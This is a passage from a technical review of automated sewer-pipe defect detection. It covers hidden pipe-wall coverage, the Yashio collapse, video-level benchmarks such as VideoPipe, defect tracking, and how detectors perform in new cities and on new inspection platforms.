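Trained inspectors miss about a quarter of defects, although the project page calls the labels "consistent and reliable" because licensed inspectors followed a common standard. Keeping the test labels secret makes such errors harder to find. Fang and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot examine a model's mistakes on the test images class by class. A team whose network raises thousands of RB alarms that are scored as false cannot check how many are real cracks the inspector missed. Haurum and Moeslund, who hold the labels, could have experts recheck a sample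 of the test images and publish corrected scores without revealing the labels.

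## Water, sediment and other things that hide the pipe wall

If a crack was under water when the camera passed, the inspector could not log it and nobody can find it in the image afterwards. Even a careful recheck of the Sewer-ML labels would therefore not add it.

Poor visibility can mean that a defect is in the image but hard to recognise because of fog, grease on the lens, blur or weak light, in which case a better model may find it. It can also mean that the defect is under water or sediment, or in the soil outside the pipe, where no image model can find it.

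### Poor images

The inspection vehicle carries the only light in the pipe, so parts of the wall stay dark. Haurum also describes sewer gases that look like mist, reflections on the water, and dirt on the lens. If the camera tilts upward, its whole view can be above the waterline, and the image then doesn't show how much water is in the pipe.

Software can correct for some of this. Dirt on the lens stays in the same place from frame to frame while the wall moves past, so a program that compares frames can separate the two. Mist matters less as the camera gets closer to the wall. But a better model won't help when heavy blur has spread a thin crack over so many pixels that it no longer stands out from the concrete, or when spray is thick enough to hide the wall.

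### How much of the wall is under water

In a circular pipe, the hidden share of the wall depends only on the water depth d, measured as a share of the diameter. Draw one line from the centre of the pipe straight down and another to the edge of the water. The angle θ between them satisfies cos θ = 1 − 2d, and the water covers the wall through this angle on both sides of the bottom. With θ in radians, this gives

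share of wall under water = θ/π = arccos(1 − 2d)/π

At a depth of 30% of the pipe's diameter, cos θ is 0.4 and θ is 66.4 degrees, so the water hides 66.4/180, or about 37%, of the wall. The water fills only 25% of the pipe's cross-section.

| Water depth, share of diameter | Wall under water | Hidden clock positions |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 5:08 to 6:52 |
| 10% | 20% | 4:46 to 7:14 |
| 15% | 25% | 4:29 to 7:31 |
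| 30% | 37% | 3:47 to 8:13 |
| 50% | 50% | 3:00 to 9:00 |
| 70% | 63% | 2:13 to 9:47 |

A flat layer of silt hides as much of the wall as water of the same depth. When water lies on top of silt, their depths add, so silt to 10% of the pipe's diameter and water for another 20% again hide 37% of the wall.

Rising water first hides defects along the bottom of the pipe, such as wear from grit, holes in the floor and the lower part of an open joint. A rigid pipe under too much load often cracks along both the top and the bottom, and even shallow water hides the lower crack. Murky water can also hide how deep the settled deposits are. A displaced joint is easier to find, because about 63% of its ring is still visible when the water depth is 30% of the pipe's diameter. Side-pipe connections and acid corrosion tend to stay visible longest, because side pipes usually join above the normal waterline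 and the acid attacks concrete above the water.

When the water depth is 30% of the pipe's diameter, about 63% of the wall is above water. If small defects are spread evenly around the wall and a detector finds 90% of those above the water, it finds 0.9 × 0.63, or 57%, of all the defects. It misses every crack along the bottom. A test against inspectors' labels would still give a recall of 90%, because the inspectors could not see the underwater defects either.

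### Estimating the water level from an image

Software has to estimate the water level before it can work out how much of the pipe wall an inspection covered. In 2020, Haurum and three colleagues at Aalborg tested water-level estimation on 11,558 images from 5,511 inspection videos, with different pipes for training and testing. Inspectors had recorded the level in steps of 10%, as the Danish standard required until a 2015 revision replaced the eleven steps with four broader classes: under 5%, 5 to 15%, 15 to 30%, and 30% or more. These better match what a person can tell apart on screen, since the camera may be partly submerged at high water.

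ResNet-50, the network with the best overall score, chose the correct step out of eleven for 39.7% of the test images and the correct class out of four for 79.3%. The researchers concluded that classes based on appearance suit machine learning better than exact quantities.

Much of that gain comes from merging the classes. The eight steps from 30% upward became a single class, so mistaking 40% for 60% no longer counts as an error. The merged class contains 70% of the test images, so AlexNet, an older network that predicted it for every image, scored 69.6%.

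Comparing the two versions on the three lowest levels is fairer, because these levels contain the same test images in both. The table gives each network's average F1 over them.

| Network | Eleven steps | Four classes |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 55.2% | 53.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 49.7% | 53.3% |

Only ResNet-50 improved. Merging the classes also left the training set dominated by the top class, which may have kept the other two networks from improving. The study gives good reason to drop distinctions that are hard to see at high water, but little evidence that the broader classes help a network at low water.

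The top class, "30% or more", also leaves a utility unsure how much of the wall the camera recorded, because the water may hide anything from 37% of the wall to all of it.

Haurum and colleagues trained the CT-GAT network on the full Sewer-ML set. It averaged an F1 of 71.3% over the four water classes, compared with 62.9% for the 2020 network on a smaller test set. An ordinary network trained only on water level reached 69.9% on the same images as CT-GAT, so learning several tasks together added only 1.4 points.

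Most Sewer-ML images show a water level of 30% or less. Haurum explains that crews sometimes postpone an inspection when a pipe is mostly full. The benchmark's defect scores therefore come mainly from pipes with most of their wall above water.

### Grading obstructions in Barcelona

In *Obstruction level detection of sewer videos using convolutional neural networks* (2020), Gutiérrez-Mondragón, Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues in Barcelona trained a network to judge how badly dirt or debris blocked a sewer, so that the operator could decide which pipes to clean first. They used short videos that crews had recorded by lowering a camera on a pole into the sewer. Operators had graded each video from "clean" to "obstructed".

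Only 148 of the 6,249 graded videos were in the two worst grades, so the researchers merged these grades and cut the other three to about the same size. They split the data by video, with 414 for training and 178 for validation, and took 30 frames from each video. The network graded every frame, and the most common grade became the grade for the video.

The network gave 55.7% of the validation videos the right grade and another 34.0% a neighbouring one. It was at least two grades off on the remaining 10%, which could mean grading a dirty pipe as clean. Guessing would be right about 25% of the time, so the network had clearly learned something. But the researchers describe no test set apart from the validation videos, and each grade had only about 45 of those. They called the performance "deployment ready", which seems generous when the network graded more than 40% of the videos wrongly, even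 if some of the operators' labels were wrong too.

The researchers also mapped which pixels contributed most to each answer. For a dirty pipe, these were mostly along the bottom and at abrupt changes in brightness. For a clean pipe, the network relied on visible rings around the wall, including a guide circle that the recording equipment drew on the screen to help operators centre the camera. The network made errors on videos with rain or unusual camera angles, which disturb the same features, so it could confuse a bad view of a pipe with a blocked pipe.

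Gutiérrez-Mondragón and colleagues argue that software should learn to cope with poor footage because such footage is common in sewer inspections. However, they planned to exclude rain-affected videos from training and build a second model to recognise rain and pass those cases to a person. This is a sensible precaution while data are scarce, but they had not yet tested it.

The Danish and Barcelona studies classify the water or the dirt itself. Neither measures how a defect detector's recall changes in field footage as the water rises or the view gets worse. For defects under water, such a test would require draining and cleaning the same pipes and filming them again.

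### The unfilmed stretch at Yashio

The sewer that collapsed at Yashio in January 2025 was 4.75 metres wide inside, large enough to walk through, but the flow was fast and the operator could not stop it. According to Saitama Prefecture's full report, crews in fiscal 2011 and 2016 sent a camera upstream towards the manhole nearest to where the sewer later collapsed. The current stopped the camera 41 metres short the first time and 35 metres short the second. The crews zoomed in from there but could not record the whole stretch.

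For the last inspection, in early 2022, the crew instead floated a camera downstream from that manhole. Spray hid the view for about the first eight seconds, and by then the camera had passed the spot that later collapsed.

The prefecture had no procedure for missing footage, and nobody filmed the stretch again. Technicians graded the rest by eye, and their B for corrosion applied to the whole section between two manholes, about 600 metres. The inspection found no need for immediate repair, according to The Japan Times (2025).

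Saitama Prefecture would consider work on the whole length of pipe between two manholes if any part of it was graded A. But where a stretch had no pictures, the prefecture gave it the same grade as the rest, in effect assuming it was no worse than the parts it had seen.

That assumption was especially risky at Yashio. *Buried Timebombs*, an article on Japan's ageing sewers, explains that hydrogen sulfide from decomposing sewage forms sulfuric acid, which corrodes concrete, and that the gas collects at bends and wherever something disturbs the flow. At Yashio, sewage dropped about 1.9 metres inside the manhole just upstream, which released the gas and disturbed the water. The pipe was therefore hardest to film close to where one would expect the worst corrosion. A utility that estimates the condition of unseen pipe from the average of what it has seen will be too optimistic in places like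 this.

Farther downstream, the 2022 footage was dim but usable, and the investigating committee argued for an A based on two details. Dark lines on the wall had the same spacing as the steel in the construction drawings, and the committee identified a white band along the top as gypsum, which forms when acid attacks concrete. The technicians did not have the structural details, and the example photographs in their manual showed a different type of pipe. Better image analysis might have helped, but a classifier trained on grades from the same manual could easily have learned to assign a B too.

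No camera could see the soil behind the wall. The committee thinks soil most likely leaked into the sewer through small gaps over a long period, leaving a growing void. A radar survey from the road in November 2020 found no void at the collapse site, but the method reaches only about 1.5 metres down, and the top of the sewer was 10.6 metres deep. In *八潮市で起きた道路陥没のメカニズム*, a lecture to engineers, committee member Kuwano (2026) said that such a void is also hard to find from inside a sewer.

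At the press conference on the final report, the committee's vice chair said the prefecture's survey method was "not inferior to those of other local governments", according to Jiji Press. That partly defends the prefecture, but it also suggests that other operators may have unfilmed stretches with passing grades. Even a correct grade might not have prevented the collapse, because the committee found that no existing repair method would have worked in such a large, fast-flowing sewer, and that the alternatives, such as closing the road or building a second sewer, went well beyond normal practice.

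### Ways to see more of the pipe

The simplest remedy is to remove whatever hides the wall. Flushing clears silt and grease, and a crew can film when the flow is low or temporarily block the pipe upstream. Lowering the water depth from 30% to 10% of the pipe's diameter exposes another 16% of the wall. But flushing can also wash away evidence, and the operator at Yashio could not hold back the trunk sewer's flow of about 230 cubic metres a minute.

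A different vehicle can also help. In February 2025, a flying drone recorded clear pictures inside the Yashio sewer. Saitama Prefecture says drones were not a common inspection method in 2021. The comparison may slightly overstate the drone's advantage, because officials had asked residents upstream to use less water that month and the flow may have been calmer.

A laser profiler can measure the pipe's shape, which a camera cannot. It projects a ring of light onto the wall and calculates the shape from it, showing whether the pipe has flattened or lost material. In pieces of the Yashio sewer recovered after the collapse, a structural layer had thinned from 225 mm to an average of about 100 mm, and most of the 250 mm inner lining nearby had gone. Losses that large should be obvious in a laser profile unless spray scatters the light.

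Laser profiling covers only the wall above the water. Below the waterline, sonar measures the depth of the silt and the rough shape of the pipe by timing the echoes of sound pulses. Together, they can map the shape of a partly full pipe, but neither will reliably find a void in the soil or a hairline crack under water, which is generally too small to show up on sonar.

Haurum reports that inspectors have made little use of these sensors because the output is hard to interpret, so researchers have far fewer recordings to train models on than they have from cameras. His group had to generate artificial 3D scans of sewers and supplement them with laboratory measurements.

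Jung and Reiterer (2024), in *Improving Sewer Damage Inspection*, propose a robot with several cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. They assign each type of damage to the sensor that suits it best and give each sensor its own model, which they expect to be more accurate than using a single sensor for every type. This makes sense because a crack shows up best in a sharp picture and a deformed pipe in a 3D scan. But the system is a concept, so the size of the gain is unknown, and without sonar it would not cover the wall under murky water.

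Voids in the soil need a separate search, and a first search can miss them. Musashino City in Tokyo checked 7.1 km of large sewers as part of the national inspection after Yashio and had confirmed no voids by the end of February 2026. A more detailed survey then found eleven (Musashino City, 2026, *下水道管路の特別重点調査結果の公表について*).

Grit collected at treatment plants may also be an indirect sign of a void. The plant downstream of Yashio collected an average of 0.29 tonnes of grit a day from 2015 to 2019 and 0.40 tonnes from 2020 to 2024. The amount per cubic metre of sewage rose by about a third, so higher flow does not explain the increase. The committee suggests studying whether such data could give early warning. But the plant serves a large network, and many other things could add grit, so the rise would have been weaker evidence at the time than it seems in hindsight.

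### Reporting a stretch as "not inspectable"

When footage is missing, the committee advises the crew to record where and why it lost the picture, then try again with better lighting or other equipment. If that also fails, the report must mark the stretch as "needs attention" or "cannot be evaluated", and experts should discuss what to do. A detector can follow the same practice by labeling each stretch as defective, without visible defects, or not inspectable.

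The software has to check whether the pipe wall is visible in the image before it looks for defects. It can estimate the water level, calculate which part of the wall is hidden, and check separately for spray, fog and blur. A detector's confidence score is not enough, because a network can classify a picture of grey mist as clean concrete with high confidence.

The results can then give the share of the wall that the camera recorded. Take an invented 60-metre pipe with water at 10% of the diameter for 45 metres and at 30% for 9 metres, while spray hides the last 6 metres completely. The camera has recorded

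(45 × 0.795 + 9 × 0.631 + 6 × 0) / 60 = 69%

of the wall. "No defect found on 69% of the wall" is much more useful to an engineer than "no defect", especially if the report also lists the hidden clock positions and the distances without a picture.

A third answer also makes it easier to inflate a score, because a developer could have the software mark every difficult image as not inspectable and report excellent recall on the rest. Anyone comparing detectors needs to know how much footage each one marked this way, and whether a person could have inspected it. Too many such answers would also leave the utility with more follow-up inspections than it can afford.

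It makes sense to start the follow-up where hidden damage is most likely, such as just below a drop with a lot of hydrogen sulfide. Earlier footage can help identify these places. At Yashio, pictures of the wall near the unfilmed stretch showed the corrosion getting worse from 2011 to 2016 and again by the last inspection. The committee concluded that the prefecture should have flagged the unfilmed stretch on that evidence.

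## Whole inspection videos: the VideoPipe challenge

Software has to follow the video from start to finish to mark one stretch of pipe as not inspectable and the next as cracked. It must find when a defect appears and merge its detections from individual frames into one report at the right distance along the pipe. Sewer-ML and other benchmarks that use separate images do not test these abilities.

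Merging repeated detections of the same defect affects the condition grade. Wang, Kumar and Cheng (2020) point out in *Automated sewer pipe defect tracking in CCTV videos based on defect detection* that evaluating a pipe's condition requires the number of unique defects. If the software reports one crack ten times, a grade based on defect frequency can be far too harsh.

### Counting frames and counting defects

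A frame score is based on whether each frame is classified correctly, while an event score counts each defect once. If a defect is visible in 40 frames and the detector flags ten of them, its frame recall is 25%. But if the software merges those ten detections into one report, the defect counts as found in the event score.

The frame score can be the more favorable one when there are false alarms. The table shows an invented one-hour survey at 25 frames a second, with 20 such defects and a false alarm in one of every thousand clean frames.

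| | Frames | Events, if false frames are isolated | Events, if false frames come in runs of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real defects | 800 | 20 | 20 |
| Found | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| Recall | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| False alarms | 89 | 89 | 9 |
| Precision | 69% | 18% | 69% |

Software with a specificity of 99.9% can still give an engineer 89 false reports from an hour of video. It could ignore any alarm that lasts fewer than three frames. If errors were independent, the chance of false alarms in three given consecutive frames would be about one in a billion. In practice, a patch of glare stays in view for a while, so the rule removes fewer false reports than it would if errors were independent. It could also discard a real defect that triggers alarms in ten scattered frames out of 40.

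High frame recall can hide missed defects as well. Suppose an inspector stops for 30 seconds at a collapse, which fills 750 frames, and drives past nine cracks that are visible for 40 frames each. A detector that flags every frame of the collapse but misses all the cracks has a frame recall of 68%, even though it has found only one of the ten defects.

### Short clips and long videos

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set up the main public test on video for a pattern recognition conference and describe it in *VideoPipe 2022 Challenge*. Its two tracks used footage from real city pipes, labelled and cross-checked by professional engineers.

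In the clip track, contestants had to name the types of defect in a short "quick-view" video, which a crew records from a pipe's opening without driving a camera through it. In the localisation track, they received full CCTV inspections and had to give the type and moment of every defect. The engineers had marked a single frame for each defect.

| | Clip track | Localisation track |
|---|---|---|
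| Videos | 9,601 | 575 |
| Total length | 55 hours | 87 hours |
| Average length | 20.7 seconds | 545 seconds |
| Classes | 16 types of defect, plus normal | 16 types of defect |
| Training and test videos | split 2:1 | 346 and 229 |
| Participants | 51 | 38 |
| Best mean average precision | 72.18% | 17.653% |
| Next awarded score | 61.99% | 4.325% |

Both tracks used mean average precision. In one, a clip counts as correct for a class if the defect appears anywhere in it. In the localisation track, a prediction must have the right class and fall close enough to the engineer's mark, and the score is averaged over tolerances of 5, 10 and 15 seconds. The VideoPipe website describes ten tolerances from 1 to 10 seconds, but the winning team's results at 5, 10 and 15 seconds average 17.65%, so the organisers evidently used those three.

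Liu and colleagues give no official baseline. Random scores would earn roughly 8% on the clips, because a clip has 1.4 of the 17 labels on average, and random guessing would earn close to nothing on the long videos. The closest thing to a baseline for the long videos is a result that the winners, Dong and Wang, report in *Technical Report of Challenge on VideoPipe Track on Temporal Defect Localization*. They also tried LACP, an existing method for finding human actions in video, which scored 2.7% or 4.0% depending on how they prepared the images.

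Dong and Wang won both tracks. Santosh Thoduka, who came second in the localisation track with 4.325%, scored 59.91% on the clips, and based both entries on a small ResNet-18 network. The gap between the tracks is therefore not due to better contestants choosing the clips.

Timing errors explain part of the gap, since Dong and Wang's score rose from 9.6% with a tolerance of 5 seconds to 18.3% with 10 and 25.0% with 15. Even at 15 seconds, the score was far below their clip score, so the system must also have missed many defects, confused their types or raised false alarms. It was also trained on fewer videos, and the average gives the rarest class, with eight examples, the same weight as the most common, with 2,770.

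These scores are four years old, and newer networks would probably do better. *ECCV DeeperAction Challenge UrbanPipe Track* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a second challenge in 2022, which drew 114 participants but included only the easier task of classifying clips.

### From a curve of scores to a list of defects

Dong and Wang's winning system was an image classifier followed by some post-processing. For training, they gave frames from the five seconds after each mark the same label as the marked frame. They took defect-free frames only from parts of the video well away from any mark, and used equal numbers of frames with and without defects.

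On a new video, the classifier produces a curve of probability over time for each type of defect. Dong and Wang smoothed each curve with a moving average and reported a defect at every peak that had no higher point within ten seconds on either side. They then moved each report three to five seconds earlier, because engineers tended to mark when a defect first appeared, whereas the classifier's probability peaked about halfway through its appearance. Adjusting these steps added 4.5 points, a quarter of the final score.

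The team set no minimum height for a peak. An average video can have up to about 50 peaks per class, so the system could submit hundreds of reports for one inspection. This does little harm to average precision, which ranks reports by score, because the weak ones fall at the bottom of the list. A utility would have to choose a cut-off score, and it couldn't tell from the 17.65% result how many defects or false reports would remain above it.

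In *Temporal Defect Localization on the CCTV Pipe Dataset*, Thoduka classified one frame per second and reported every class whose score exceeded its threshold, so one defect can produce a new report for every second it stays in view. He acknowledges a high number of false positives.

Both contestants also found that frame scores were a poor guide to event scores. Thoduka's score on validation frames did not follow the same trend as his competition score. Versions of Dong and Wang's network saved early or midway through training scored about three points higher in the competition than later ones. Using a larger network lowered their score by one point, and combining five networks lowered it by 3.1. A team that picks its detector by frame score can therefore end up with one that is worse at reporting defects.

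### Following a defect across frames

Another way to handle duplicates is tracking, which means matching boxes that show the same defect from one frame to the next. Wang and colleagues combined a Kalman filter, which predicts where a box will move from its motion so far, with a network trained to give pictures of the same defect similar lists of numbers. The survey *Vision-Based Defect Inspection and Condition Assessment for Sewer Pipes* lists this as the first work on tracking sewer defects.

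Its IDF1 was 57.4%. This F1 score credits a detection only if the software also gives it the right identity, so it falls when the software counts one crack as two or two cracks as one. Giving more weight to appearance and type tended to raise the score, while giving more weight to motion could lower it. This is plausible because a sewer inspector may stop, turn the camera and zoom, which can make a box jump across the screen although the defect has not moved.

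Tang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *A Method for Automatically Locating Defects in CCTV Inspection Data*, tracked defects by fixed rules and then calculated their distance from the end of the pipe and their position on a map. They measured tracking with

MOTA = 1 − (missed objects + false objects + identity switches) / real objects

where all the counts are totals over the frames. Over ten test videos, it ranged from 0.89 to −1.46. In the best video, errors amounted to 11% of the real objects. In the worst, there were almost two and a half times as many errors as real objects. An average over the ten would hide the fact that the method was close to useless on some pipes.

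Tracking fixed parts of the pipe is easier. In *Automated Detection and Tracking of Sewer Pipeline Structural Elements*, Wientjes, Ton and Maathuis count joints and inlets in Dutch 360-degree images. They chose joints and inlets partly because these look much alike from pipe to pipe. Their mean average precision of 96.8% is for boxes in single images, so it doesn't measure whether the count for a whole pipe is right.

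### Finding when a defect is in view

*Semi-Supervised Pipe Video Temporal Defect Interval Localization* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes PipeSPO, a system for finding the whole interval during which a defect is visible. It analyses the sequence of frames rather than each frame alone. The researchers built it with about 3,500 videos (185 hours), some of them from VideoPipe. Defects are visible in about 15% of the footage. Inspectors' reports rarely say when a defect goes out of view, so the researchers added start and end times to the test videos by hand.

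The score for each predicted interval is its overlap with the real interval divided by the total time the two cover together. PipeSPO averaged 41.89% across minimum required scores from 0.1 to 0.7, compared with 33.75% for the best existing method and 12.30% for frame-by-frame classification.

| Required overlap | Frame by frame | PipeSPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29.6% | 74.5% |
| 0.3 | 15.4% | 52.3% |
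| 0.5 | 6.2% | 30.2% |
| 0.7 | 1.9% | 8.2% |

The highest overlap requirement is stricter than most utilities need. If a defect is in view for ten seconds and the software reports a ten-second interval that starts two seconds late, the overlap is 0.67 and the prediction fails. The results at 0.1 or 0.3 are more relevant for directing an inspector to the right part of a video, and at those thresholds the advantage over frame-by-frame classification is large.

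But some of that advantage comes from the operator's behavior, because PipeSPO estimates the camera's motion, which can reveal where the operator stopped for a closer look. Without this information, its average fell from 41.89% to 30.55%. The cue is useful for searching archived videos, but it would be missing if a vehicle drove through the pipe without stopping, and it can't help with defects the operator overlooked. The researchers also cut recordings longer than ten minutes into segments before dividing the data, so parts of one inspection may have ended up in both training and testing.

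PipeSPO's 41.89% is not comparable with the 17.65% in VideoPipe, because PipeSPO does not have to classify defects by type. It also does not predict how many defects an interval contains or how severe they are.

### Scoring by metre of pipe

In *Automatic Defect Detection in Sewer Network using Deep Learning based Object Detector*, Ha, Schalter and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of repeated frames by turning each video into one long picture of the pipe wall, as if the pipe had been cut open and laid flat. The German team trained a detector on 14.7 km of Berlin sewers and tested it on ten whole pipes.

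The detector's mean average precision was only 5.8%. Looking at the pictures, the researchers found that it often marked the right area but drew one large box where the experts had drawn several small ones, or the reverse. There is no obvious way to count the defects in a patch of fine cracks. The experts said they mainly needed to know which metres of pipe had defects and of what type, so the researchers divided the pictures into short sections and scored those instead.

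By that measure, the detector classified 73% of the sections correctly. It found 391 of the 579 sections with defects, a recall of 68%, and raised false alarms in 126 others. In a separate review, the experts counted 1,549 defects and connections in the ten pipes and judged that the detector had missed 261, a recall of 83%. The detector's score on the same ten pipes was therefore 5.8%, 68% or 83%, depending on the method of evaluation.

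The section score is lenient because one correct box is enough, even if the section also has other types of defect. The researchers picked the ten pipes by hand to include every defect type, and half the sections had a defect. If only 5% of sections had one, the precision would fall from 76% to about 14%.

Ha and colleagues report that missed severe defects made up only 0.77% of all objects (12 of 1,549). This is not the share of severe defects that the detector missed. The detector found none of the settled deposits, probably because flattening the pipe into an image removes the depth that makes a deposit recognisable. The experts also noted that it often reported the same defect several times, so reports still had to be merged after the pipe was unrolled.

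### Moments, distances and missing pictures

A repair crew needs to know how far along the pipe the damage is, but VideoPipe scores only when it appears in the video. If the inspection vehicle is moving at 0.25 metres per second, an error of 5 seconds puts the location off by 1.25 metres, and an error of 15 seconds puts it off by 3.75 metres. If the vehicle is standing still, the same errors don't change the location. Two systems with equal VideoPipe scores could therefore differ considerably in how accurately they direct a crew to the damage.

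A single timestamp also can't show the length of a defect that runs along the pipe. In *submission format*, a post on the competition forum, sthoduka (2022) asked whether a prediction could list several timestamps, and the organisers replied that it could not. Ten metres of sediment therefore get one timestamp, as a single hole does. The test also leaves out severity and clock position.

Work from 2026 has not closed these gaps. *Edge-Optimized Vision-Language Models for Underground Infrastructure Assessment* (2026) describes a robot system that merges detections of the same defect within a set distance and then writes a summary. Setting the distance too short leaves duplicates, while setting it too long can merge separate cracks. The system's F1 of 0.759 measures how well it marks defects in images, not how well it merges detections. The transformers that Fang and colleagues tested in September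 2026 still classify single images, so a utility would need other software to turn their output into a list of defects with distances.

None of these scores accounts for pipe that the camera failed to record. If spray hides the wall for eight seconds, as it did at Yashio, the engineers labeling the video can't mark any defects there, and a detector loses no points for reporting none.

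## New cities, cameras and pipe materials

A detector that works on whole videos may still fail in another city, because the pipes, cameras and inspectors' habits differ from those in its training data (distribution shift). Meijer, Scholten and colleagues held out whole inspections for testing, but this does not test for distribution shift when every pipe is concrete and every picture comes from the same type of camera.

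To measure how much a detector's score drops on new footage, a tester has to run the detector without retraining it and compare the score with the one on footage from its original setting. If developers first retrain the detector on local images, the new score shows how well it adapts, which a utility also needs to know, but it doesn't show how much the score drops without retraining.

### What differs between sewer networks

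A network learns from pairs of an image x and a label y. A new city can change how a given defect looks, p(x|y), how often it occurs, p(y), and which label an inspector would give the same image, p(y|x). Training on more varied images may help with changes in appearance, and adjusting the decision threshold may help with changes in frequency. A different coding standard requires new labels or a way to translate the old ones.

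How a pipe looks on camera depends heavily on its material. Concrete is rough, while plastic is smooth and reflects the camera's lamp. Some methods work in only one kind of pipe. *Automatic Analysis of Sewer Pipes Based on Unrolled Monocular Fisheye Images* (2019) describes an earlier system that worked out the camera's position from the mortar lines along the wall, which limited it to masonry sewers.

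The image also depends on the pipe's diameter and the type of camera. In a pipe four times as wide, the wall is four times as far from a centred camera, so a crack covers a quarter as many pixels across and the same lamp lights the wall about a sixteenth as strongly. A swivelling camera gives close-ups of whatever the inspector pointed it at, while a fisheye lens records the whole wall at once but distorts it.

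Coding standards classify defects differently. A British image collection from the research company WRc has 72 defect codes in 31 broad groups, compared with 17 classes in Sewer-ML. Operators also vary in how they apply a single standard. Trenchless Technology, a trade magazine, reports that certified American operators often ignore slight encrustation at joints or log it as one defect.

Repairs also make defects harder to identify correctly. The magazine shows a defective liner whose fabric resembles roots. Wrinkles in a lining can look like a deformed pipe, and a dark patch can look like a hole, as one did in the last inspection of the Potomac Interceptor.

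Accuracy can vary widely even within one city. Ha and colleagues first split their Berlin pipes into training and test sets at random, several times. The detector was very accurate on some splits and completely failed to recognise severe defects on others. Some splits put most of the breaks or obstacles in the test set, so the detector had hardly trained on them. A low score in one new city can therefore partly reflect which pipes were in the test set.

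### From Danish pipes to a floating capsule

In September 2026, Fang and colleagues adapted networks trained on Sewer-ML to pictures from a sewer capsule, a small camera unit that floats through the pipe. They used transfer learning, which takes a network trained on one image set and continues training it on another. The network keeps the filters it has learned, so it needs fewer new examples than one that starts from random weights.

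The capsule set has 3,530 images, each with one of five labels: detachment, breakage, deformation, obstacle or normal. The researchers trained on 2,353 images and tested on the other 1,177, of which 48% were normal.

| Network | Correct, of 1,177 | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hybrid of convolutional network and transformer | 1,135 | 96.43% | 93.53% | 96.72% |
| Transformer, smallest version | 1,033 | 87.76% | 83.28% | 80.44% |
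| ResNet-50 | 1,030 | 87.51% | 82.35% | 81.12% |

The 96.43% was measured after training on capsule images. The researchers discuss it as a result of transfer learning, but do not plainly state that all three networks had started with Sewer-ML weights. They checked accuracy 20 times, after every second pass through the training data, and reported the best of these results, all measured on the same images. They also don't explain how they divided the images into training and evaluation sets, so images from one pipe may be in both.

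One column in their results seems to be mislabeled. It lists the hybrid's F1 for normal pipe as 94.90%, but a network with only 42 errors on these images cannot score below 96.1% on that measure. The figure is probably the average F1 over the five classes.

Fang and colleagues ran a second experiment to test the value of prior training. They swapped the two sets, which left 1,177 images for training and 2,353 for testing, and trained each network once from random weights and once from Sewer-ML weights. The Sewer-ML weights gave better results throughout, but the paper shows this comparison only as curves, without numerical scores. They did not test training sets smaller than 1,177 images, so the smallest workable training set remains unknown.

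The experiment shows that pretraining on Danish sewer images works better than starting from random weights. Random weights are a weak baseline, because most developers start from a network trained on everyday photographs, and the experiment does not show that sewer images work better than those.

All the capsule scores were measured after retraining. Testing without retraining would have been possible for most of the classes, since Sewer-ML also has labels for breaks, deformation, obstacles and normal pipe. The capsule scores also can't be compared directly with the Sewer-ML scores, because the metrics and the number of classes differ. The smallest transformer, for example, scored 60.28% F2-CIW over 17 classes on Sewer-ML and 87.76% accuracy over five classes on the capsule images.

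Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the capsule set is small and comes from one inspection platform. They write that the results may not hold for other cities, pipe materials, defect standards, imaging conditions or robots, and they plan tests across regions and devices. They have not yet measured the networks' speed, memory use or energy use on an inspection robot's hardware.

### Danish-trained networks in Louisiana

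Newaz and colleagues came closest to a direct test by applying networks trained on Sewer-ML to 50,000 frames from the small city of Carencro, Louisiana. They labelled every consecutive frame for five of the Danish classes: deformation, displaced joints, settled deposits, branch pipes and connections with construction changes. Their wording suggests that they did not retrain the networks, but they never say so explicitly.

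The best network's F1-Normal fell by only 2.94 points, from 93.08% on the Sewer-ML validation set to 90.14% in Carencro. This fall understates the decline in performance, because F1-Normal rises with the share of normal frames, which is much higher in Carencro.

The published scores make it possible to work out how many. Newaz and colleagues also give an F2 for normal frames, and the two scores together determine the recall R and precision P for normal frames:

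3/R = 5/F2 − 2/F1

1/P = 2/F1 − 1/R

One of the 16 networks tested had an F1 of 88.76% and an F2 of 95.17%, which gives a recall of 99.99% and a precision of 79.8%. It called practically every frame normal and was right about 80% of the time, so about 80% of the frames must have been normal. For the best network, the same equations give a recall of 99.2% and a precision of 82.6%. In 10,000 frames, that would give roughly the following counts.

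| | Called normal | Flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal frames | 7,918 | 62 | 7,980 |
| Frames with at least one of the five classes | 1,670 | 350 | 2,020 |

The best network therefore flagged only about 17% of the frames it should have, whereas its F1-Normal score on Sewer-ML implies that it flagged at least 83% there.

| | Sewer-ML | Carencro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1-Normal, best network | 93.08% | 90.14% | −2.94 points |
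| F1-Normal if a program always answers "normal" | about 69% | about 89% | +20 points |
| Share of non-normal images that the best network flagged | at least 83% | about 17% | −66 points or more |

The new city is only one possible cause of this drop. Sewer-ML's non-normal images come from moments when an inspector logged something, whereas Carencro includes every frame where a joint or branch pipe is small, distant or blurred. The people who labelled Carencro may also have counted smaller displacements than a Danish inspector would. Separating these causes would require consecutive labelled frames from Denmark.

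Part of the loss may be easy to recover. The best network's mean average precision in Carencro was 33.1%, while random guessing would score about 5%. The network was still much better than chance at ranking frames with a defect or connection above other frames, but few of those frames scored high enough to trigger an alarm. A utility could label some local footage and use it to choose a lower threshold without retraining the network, though this would cause more false alarms. Newaz and colleagues give no mean average precision for Sewer-ML, so the fall on that measure is unknown.

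Their extension of MSHViT raised mean average precision in three of eight pairs and lowered it in five, and the average over all eight fell from 27.3% to 25.6%. They conclude that the extension generalises much better than the plain version, but these results support that only for some networks.

Sewer-ML scores were also a poor guide to which network would do best in Carencro, Louisiana. Among the six plain MSHViT versions built on ResNet or TResNet, the one with the highest F2-CIW on Sewer-ML had the lowest mean average precision in Carencro (22.9%), and the one with the highest mean average precision there (31.3%) ranked fifth on Sewer-ML.

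### Learning from a few local examples

If a detector does poorly in a new city, the obvious remedy is to label some local images and train it further. Few-shot learning tries to make do with a handful. The January 2026 thesis *AI-Based Culvert-Sewer Inspection* applies it to marking the pixels of defects, using a set of 12,230 images with eight defect classes. The method works in four steps:

1. Someone marks the defect's pixels in a few example images.
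2. A network turns each part of these images into a list of numbers. The software averages the lists over the marked pixels to get a prototype for that defect.
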